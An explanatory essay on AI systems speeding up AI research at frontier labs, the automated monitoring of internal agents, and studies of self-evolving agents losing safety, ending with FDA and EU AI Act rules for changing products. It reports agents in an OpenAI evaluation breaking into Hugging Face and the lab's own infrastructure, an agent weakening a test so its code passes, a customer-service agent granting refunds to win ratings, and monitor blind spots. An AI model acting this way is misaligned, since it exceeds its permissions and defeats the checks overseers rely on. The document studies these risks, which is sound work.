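In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a measure of who directs the work, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work AI does with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building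 AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic based this index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess work that AI produced. The share can also rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. If people lead 100 tasks and Claude adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 26% of the total. Some of the growth may come from such added tasks, since Anthropic says its staff use Claude for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for a class of errors, work that its supervising engineer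 thought would have taken a person four years.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not the work succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* therefore treats the ratio as a measure of how much work researchers delegate to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

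OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set research priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### From more code to faster progress

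Writing code eight times as fast doesn't make a laboratory progress eight times as fast, because the rest of the work still takes time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also cites, gives the overall gain. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on an AI safety forum, puts the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for AI progress. The formula also gives 1.15 if engineering accounts for about 35% of the work that determines the pace of progress.

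A newer estimate is much higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

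METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI, so AI was making the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a roughly similar figure from September, when Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card describing its tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

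The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most benchmark tasks also have clear answers.

Anthropic's employees gave METR far higher figures. Those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already concluded that a staff survey revealed little about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

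A twelvefold speed-up on part of the work is consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. If it applied to 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before, the overall speed-up would be 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12), or about 2. Making AI infinitely fast at that 55% would raise this only to 2.2. Much more acceleration would require AI to take over some of the other 45%, which probably includes a lot of deciding what to work on.

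### Agents with a goal and agents with a question

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the results by how much of a gap they closed:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the two in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%.

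The agents designed every experiment, so people had largely stopped participating in Drexler's sense. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours.

Agents have done much worse without such a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the results apply to agents as of July 2026. The contrast with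 the April project still makes sense, because an agent without a score has to judge its own progress instead of measuring it after every experiment.

Anthropic tested that judgement on 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful direction. Researchers showed a model the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, then chose between the model's step and the person's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An agent in charge of a project would face both kinds of moment without labels to distinguish them.

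Agents do a growing share of the work, but for now people provide most of the guidance. In an internal study, Anthropic found that its engineers tended to delegate work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and to keep most design decisions for themselves. They were already changing what they delegated as the models improved.

### An inner loop with the product inside it

Drexler relied on close oversight of applications to keep fast research safe. This approach works only if the systems inside the research loop can't affect the outside world and their faults don't pass unnoticed into the next model.

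In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It restored the service with more restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Oversight of applications couldn't have prevented the break-in, because the agents were being tested and weren't serving customers. Drexler wanted people to monitor research systems, so the episode is evidence against poorly guarded development loops more than against all fast ones. It also shows that a research system can cause harm without being released.

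A company can use a model to develop its successors without ever releasing it. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A released agent has gone through release tests before it helps build the next model, but an unreleased one may not have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

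A coding agent that helps build the next model can pass its faults on to it. Suppose Anthropic asks an agent to remove private medical records from the next model's training data and to write a test that checks the result. If the agent thinks a record is private only when it contains a name, it will leave in records that identify patients by address, and its test will miss them for the same reason. The next model will then learn from those records. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

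If a fault has a chance *q* of passing from each model to its successor, it lasts 1/(1 − *q*) generations on average. That is ten generations when *q* is 90% and two when it is 50%.

Monitoring on this scale is mostly automatic. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000, more than 21,000 that month. Another system examined work afterward and sent about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today reports that the second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people saw roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

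Software therefore does nearly all of the monitoring that Drexler expected people to do, and the number of actions it blocks can't show how many harmful ones it misses.

Restricting one model also does little to slow the loop. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the next week, the reinforcement learning compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers probably moved some of their work to other models. That may still have been a good outcome for security.

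### Separate roles for one model

Even when the same model is both the developer and the product, a company can give different jobs to different runs of it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can take effect. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat website.

How much such a reviewer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the writer:

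*P*(fault gets through) = *P*(writer makes it) × *P*(reviewer misses it, given that the writer made it)

If the writer makes a certain mistake in one change out of 100 and the reviewer misses a fifth of such mistakes, one change in 500 still has the mistake after review. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding that led to the mistake, it misses nearly all of them, and the rate stays close to one in 100. In Anthropic's test, Claude caught mistakes that human engineers had made and overlooked. It may do worse on code that Claude wrote, because the reviewer could miss the same things the writer did.

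Drexler's safeguards against collusion don't help here, because copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating. How much protection a company gets depends on what it keeps separate.

| What is separate | A fault it can stop | A fault that can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The writer believed a misleading comment in a file that the reviewer never reads | Every copy of the model has the same false belief |
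| Weights | One model has a false belief | Both models picked it up from similar training data |
| Permissions | An agent weakens a test so that its own code will pass | The test never covered the fault |
| Approval by a person | The agents did the wrong job well | The person had no time to look closely |

Permissions matter most when an agent could change how others judge its work. A laboratory can put the scoring out of the agent's reach, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent could then write training code but not edit the tests for the next model or approve its own changes. Such a rule works whether or not the writer and reviewer share weights, as long as the scaffold or operating system enforces it.

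Human approval is the hardest of these to keep up. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading code in 2024, reading eight times as much with the same care would take the whole working day. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck. A company can have its engineers read only the most important changes, or it can leave more of the reading to Claude. Either way, someone has to decide which changes a person must see, and if Claude makes that decision too, people lose part of their control over approval.

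Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Unlike subagents, these evaluators would work for a different employer. One difficulty is redaction. In METR's study, which began before this plan, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but says that publishing the details could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster.

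## Testing and approving a product that keeps changing

Drexler's case for testing a product before release relies on the product staying fixed. If it keeps learning, the value of those tests depends on whether it stays as safe as it was when it passed them.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety of several AI systems before and after they improved themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the part of the scaffold that decides how often to call the model and how to combine its answers). The paper calls the harmful side effects of such changes "misevolution". The table gives three of its results, with higher figures meaning safer.

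| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each row comes from a different model, so the table can't show which kind of change is most dangerous.

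### How each change affected safety

Shao and colleagues studied changes to the weights by testing four models that had trained themselves with a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from whether its answers work when run. After training, the share of safe responses to 400 harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two models that specialised in code had refused nearly a third of requests for malicious software before training, and refused 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards.

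The invented problems contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the coding models on its own correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, whereas the original method had reduced it to 63.5%. Training a model on harmless work can therefore weaken its refusals. But these were small models that responded unsafely to about a third of the harmful requests even before the training, and a commercial model with more safety training might be less affected. Further safety training on 1,000 examples recovered most of the loss in one model, but people had to supply the examples.

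The memory result comes from a coding agent that worked through 50 SWE-bench problems over three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused far fewer requests for malicious code. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals without affecting its coding score. Deleting the memories would presumably restore the rest, but the agent would also lose the gain they brought, a rise in its success rate from 46% to 60% on a set of 50 SWE-bench problems.

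Memory can change an agent's behavior suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversation with a customer-service agent and tested it every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

In a larger version with 40 cases, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. Leading models given these memories often put past ratings ahead of the interests of the customer or the company, and none did so without the memories. This version shows that memories can mislead an agent, but not how often an agent would form such memories on its own.

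For the workflow, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to use a model on Python exercises. The winning workflow generates three answers and then has the model choose among them. It raised the score on the exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%, and nothing in it looks dangerous. But suppose the model refuses a harmful request 36.3% of the time and the selection step prefers any real answer to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do:

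0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%. The calculation assumes the three attempts are independent, which is probably not quite true, but it shows how a scaffold can remove most of a model's refusals without changing the model. Adding an instruction at the selection step to avoid unsafe answers helped only a little.

In the tool experiment, agents based on eight models made a tool for one task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. They handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In slightly more than half of these cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool unsafely. The experiment didn't measure safety before the agents made the tools, so it can't show that safety declined.

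Checking a tool when an agent writes it isn't enough. In one of the researchers' illustrations, an agent made a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients.

The changes to weights, memory and workflow generally made the systems better at the tasks they practised, so a developer who retested only those tasks would have seen an improvement. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that evidence of capability isn't evidence of safety.

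### Later experiments

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect of memory with seven models. Their agents saved experience from harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful instructions. Unsafe behaviour increased for every model on all three benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

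The longer prompt doesn't explain the increase. In another version of the experiment, memories raised GPT-4o's rate on the web tasks to 51%, while an equal amount of added instructions left it at 38%. Zhao and colleagues think agents are more inclined to act because the memories describe how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them.

Unsafe behavior probably increased partly because the agents became more competent. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the memories helped the agent produce output in the right format. Without the memories, the agent may have tried the harmful task and failed. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, agents behaved more safely but also completed fewer harmless tasks.

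*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. When all the earlier tasks were harmless, the agents caused harm in an average of 1.5% of later tasks, compared with 13.1% when some of the earlier tasks had been malicious.

The two studies may not conflict, because Zhao and colleagues tested agents on harmful requests and Mao and colleagues on harmless ones. Harmless experience could make an agent more willing to obey a bad request without making it cause harm during ordinary work. But Mao and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with two of their combinations, and its 16.0% rate of harm without any malicious tasks is hard to reconcile with the 1.5%.

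Mao and colleagues also tested remedies on one agent, using two methods for saving skills. Checking each skill when the agent wrote it and again when the agent retrieved it for a later task reduced harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also cut completion of the later tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version, which replaced a skill only if the repaired one still worked on harmless tasks, reduced harm to 5.3% with 52.0% of tasks completed. Filtering skills for usefulness alone reduced harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, so ordinary quality control may prevent much of the harm.

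*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied harm in ordinary office and household work. The agent was a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. It could change its standing instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. In one case, the agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, instead of by default.

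In the final tests, assistants that had changed themselves failed on safety in 316 of 720 cases, while unchanged copies never failed. This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for cases where only the changed assistant would fail. Across all 3,435 cases in that search, the changed assistants failed 32.2% of the time and the unchanged ones 24.3%. Only the changed assistant failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one in 242, so the changes also prevented some failures. Even these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the search was designed to find failures.

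### When a test result carries over

A test supports a claim about the product in the state the developer tested. Let *s* stand for everything in the product that can change and last, meaning its stored notes and tools, its scaffold and its weights, and let *p*(*s*) be the chance that it fails on a typical task in that state. Tests at release estimate *p*(*s*₀). For the result to hold at a later time *t*, there has to be a range of states *R* such that

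*p*(*s*) ≤ the acceptable limit for every *s* in *R*, and *s*ₜ is in *R*

With a fixed product, *R* contains only *s*₀, so the developer only has to confirm that nothing has changed. If a product learns, the developer needs evidence about states that don't exist yet.

A company can test how an agent behaves after it has changed through use by creating a sample of its later states. Suppose the company tests a customer-service agent 300 times at release and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, a run of 300 tests without a failure would happen only about 5% of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. It could then let 300 copies of the agent work for a month with different simulated customers and test each copy once. If none failed, the company could be equally confident that the average failure rate after a month of work was below 1%, provided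 real customers resemble the simulated ones.

An average can hide a few very bad copies. If one copy in 200 has learned a habit that makes it fail every time, the average failure rate is only 0.5%, and the trial has a 22% chance of including no such copy. The trial also doesn't measure performance in the second month. Shao's refund agent, for example, would have passed a test given after 50 rounds.

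The other approach is to limit what the product can do, whatever state it is in. If the scaffold blocks all email to outside addresses, nothing the agent writes in its memory can make it email a customer's records to a stranger. One good test of the block is then enough for every possible memory, as long as the agent can't change the block or get around it with another tool.

Such limits matter most where an agent might otherwise rely on its memory. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes EAL-Bench, a benchmark that examines how false memories of permission can lead agents to take unauthorised actions. A scaffold that checks permissions against a record outside the agent's memory would stop many of these actions. It wouldn't stop an assistant from telling an authorised recipient more than they need to know, because that depends on the message's content.

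### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for approving narrow AI products that change, called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

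The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that a manufacturer includes the plan in its original marketing application so that the FDA can authorise the changes in advance. The manufacturer then doesn't have to submit a new application for each change the plan covers. Some changes the plan doesn't cover still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

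A plan has three parts. The description of modifications states what the manufacturer intends to change. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol deals with those risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults. It trained the software on images from two makers' scanners, and hospitals are now buying scanners from a third maker. The new images have a different contrast, so the software misses more cases. With invented figures, the company's plan might look like this:

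| Part of the plan | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The company may retrain the weights for new scanners. The condition, the patients and the form of the output stay the same. |
| Modification protocol | The company trains on old and new images together, then tests the software on 500 unseen X-rays of collapsed lungs from the new scanner. It must be 95% confident that the software finds between 90% and 100% of such cases. Detection on the old scanners may not fall by more than one point from the originally authorised version, and false alarms must stay below a set limit. |
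| Impact assessment | Retraining could make the software worse on old scanners, so the protocol tests those too. The new images might come mainly from large hospitals with sicker patients, so the company must also collect some from small ones. |

If the new version finds 465 of the 500 cases, its detection rate is 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90.4% to 95%, and it passes this part of the test. If the company had tested only 200 cases and the software had found 186, the rate would also be 93%, but the interval would run from about 89% to 96%, and the version would fail. Setting the rule in advance matters because a company that has just seen a 93% detection rate will be tempted to call it good enough.

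The protocol also has to limit repeated attempts. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tests ten such versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The plan could allow only a few attempts or require new test images for each attempt.

The FDA would approve a procedure for making new versions instead of a single version. The description sets the range of permitted changes, and the company uses the protocol to test each new state of the software before it reaches patients. Drexler describes upgrades in a similar way. The FDA would no longer review every version itself, so much would depend on whether the company follows the protocol and whether the protocol covers the right tests.

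The X-ray plan works because the software's job doesn't change. Doctors can establish the correct answer for each test image, and the company decides when to replace the old version. The plan wouldn't cover adding pneumonia detection to the software.

### The European Union's rules on planned changes

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, it must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

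Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them at the original assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time, so announcing that a system will learn shouldn't be enough to avoid a new assessment.

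When a system keeps learning after deployment, its biased outputs may influence the data it later learns from. Article 15(4) of the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible, and to address any that remain. Suppose a recruitment system recommends 60 graduates of one university and 40 of another, and employers hire half of each group. If the system then learns to recommend candidates who resemble the people hired, its data will include 30 graduates of the first university and 20 of the second. It may then rank graduates of the first university higher, although employers hired both groups at the same rate.

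In the US, the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan for changes, while the EU's AI Act lets providers carry out their own conformity assessment for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment. A provider might therefore approve its own description of how its system will change.

The definition of a substantial modification is also hard to apply. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, by a working group of companies preparing for the law, calls the definition vague and says it creates uncertainty.

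According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), recent amendments postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which many agents are built on. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold for these rules: a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one when the modification uses a third as much computing power as the original training. The threshold determines who has legal duties. It would be a poor guide to when a product needs retesting, because an agent's behavior can change without any training. Saved text cut the refusals of Shao's coding agent by nearly half.

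### Whether a plan could cover a general agent

The X-ray company can't list its future weights in advance, just as nobody can list everything a general agent will write in its memory or every tool it will make. The company's plan still works because the same test remains suitable for every new version. But a general agent can learn to do tasks that weren't in its test, so the test may become less relevant as the agent learns more.

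A plan for an office assistant could still set limits, for example by letting the assistant add notes and tools but not change its weights, scaffold or permissions. Each night, the system could collect the day's changes, test the updated assistant on a fixed set of tasks that includes requests it should refuse, and restore the previous day's copy if the assistant fails. Shao and colleagues recommend similar measures, including safety tests before an update takes effect, saved versions that developers can restore, and human review of any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety limits. They consider these measures necessary but not sufficient.

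The cost of testing would affect who could use such a plan. At Live-SWE-agent's 68 cents per task, a nightly test of 300 tasks would cost $204, far too much for one person's assistant. If 10,000 people shared the same notes and tools, each would pay about two cents a night. A requirement to test every update would therefore favour pooled learning, but notes about one person's own work can't be pooled.

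Another safeguard, which takes fewer resources, is to monitor the agent while it works. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an assistant's written reasoning before its answer goes out. In a test with one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to standing instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning looks harmless, so a plan that allows new tools would also need to require tests of the tools themselves.

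Das and colleagues changed only one part of the assistant at a time, but a real agent might change several. A note with the instruction "always send complete records" may be harmless while the reporting tool hides private details, and the tool may be harmless while a person checks each report. If an agent saves the note and rewrites the tool, each change could pass a separate test and the agent could still leak the records. The nightly test would have to use the complete updated assistant, and even then it would catch the leak only if one of its tasks involved private records.

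A company can make the problem much easier by giving the agent a narrower job. An assistant that only books appointments for a clinic could learn doctors' preferences and write small scheduling tools, while its permissions block access to medical records. Testers could check a wide sample of calendars and requests, and the plan would resemble the one for X-rays. A plan for an agent that may learn any office task would have to rely far more on monitoring and returning to earlier versions.

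Returning to an earlier version can work well for memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that in one set of tests, the rate of unsafe responses fell substantially when the agents' memories were removed. But restoring yesterday's memory can't unsend an email the agent sent this morning, so a plan also has to specify which actions a person must approve before the agent takes them.
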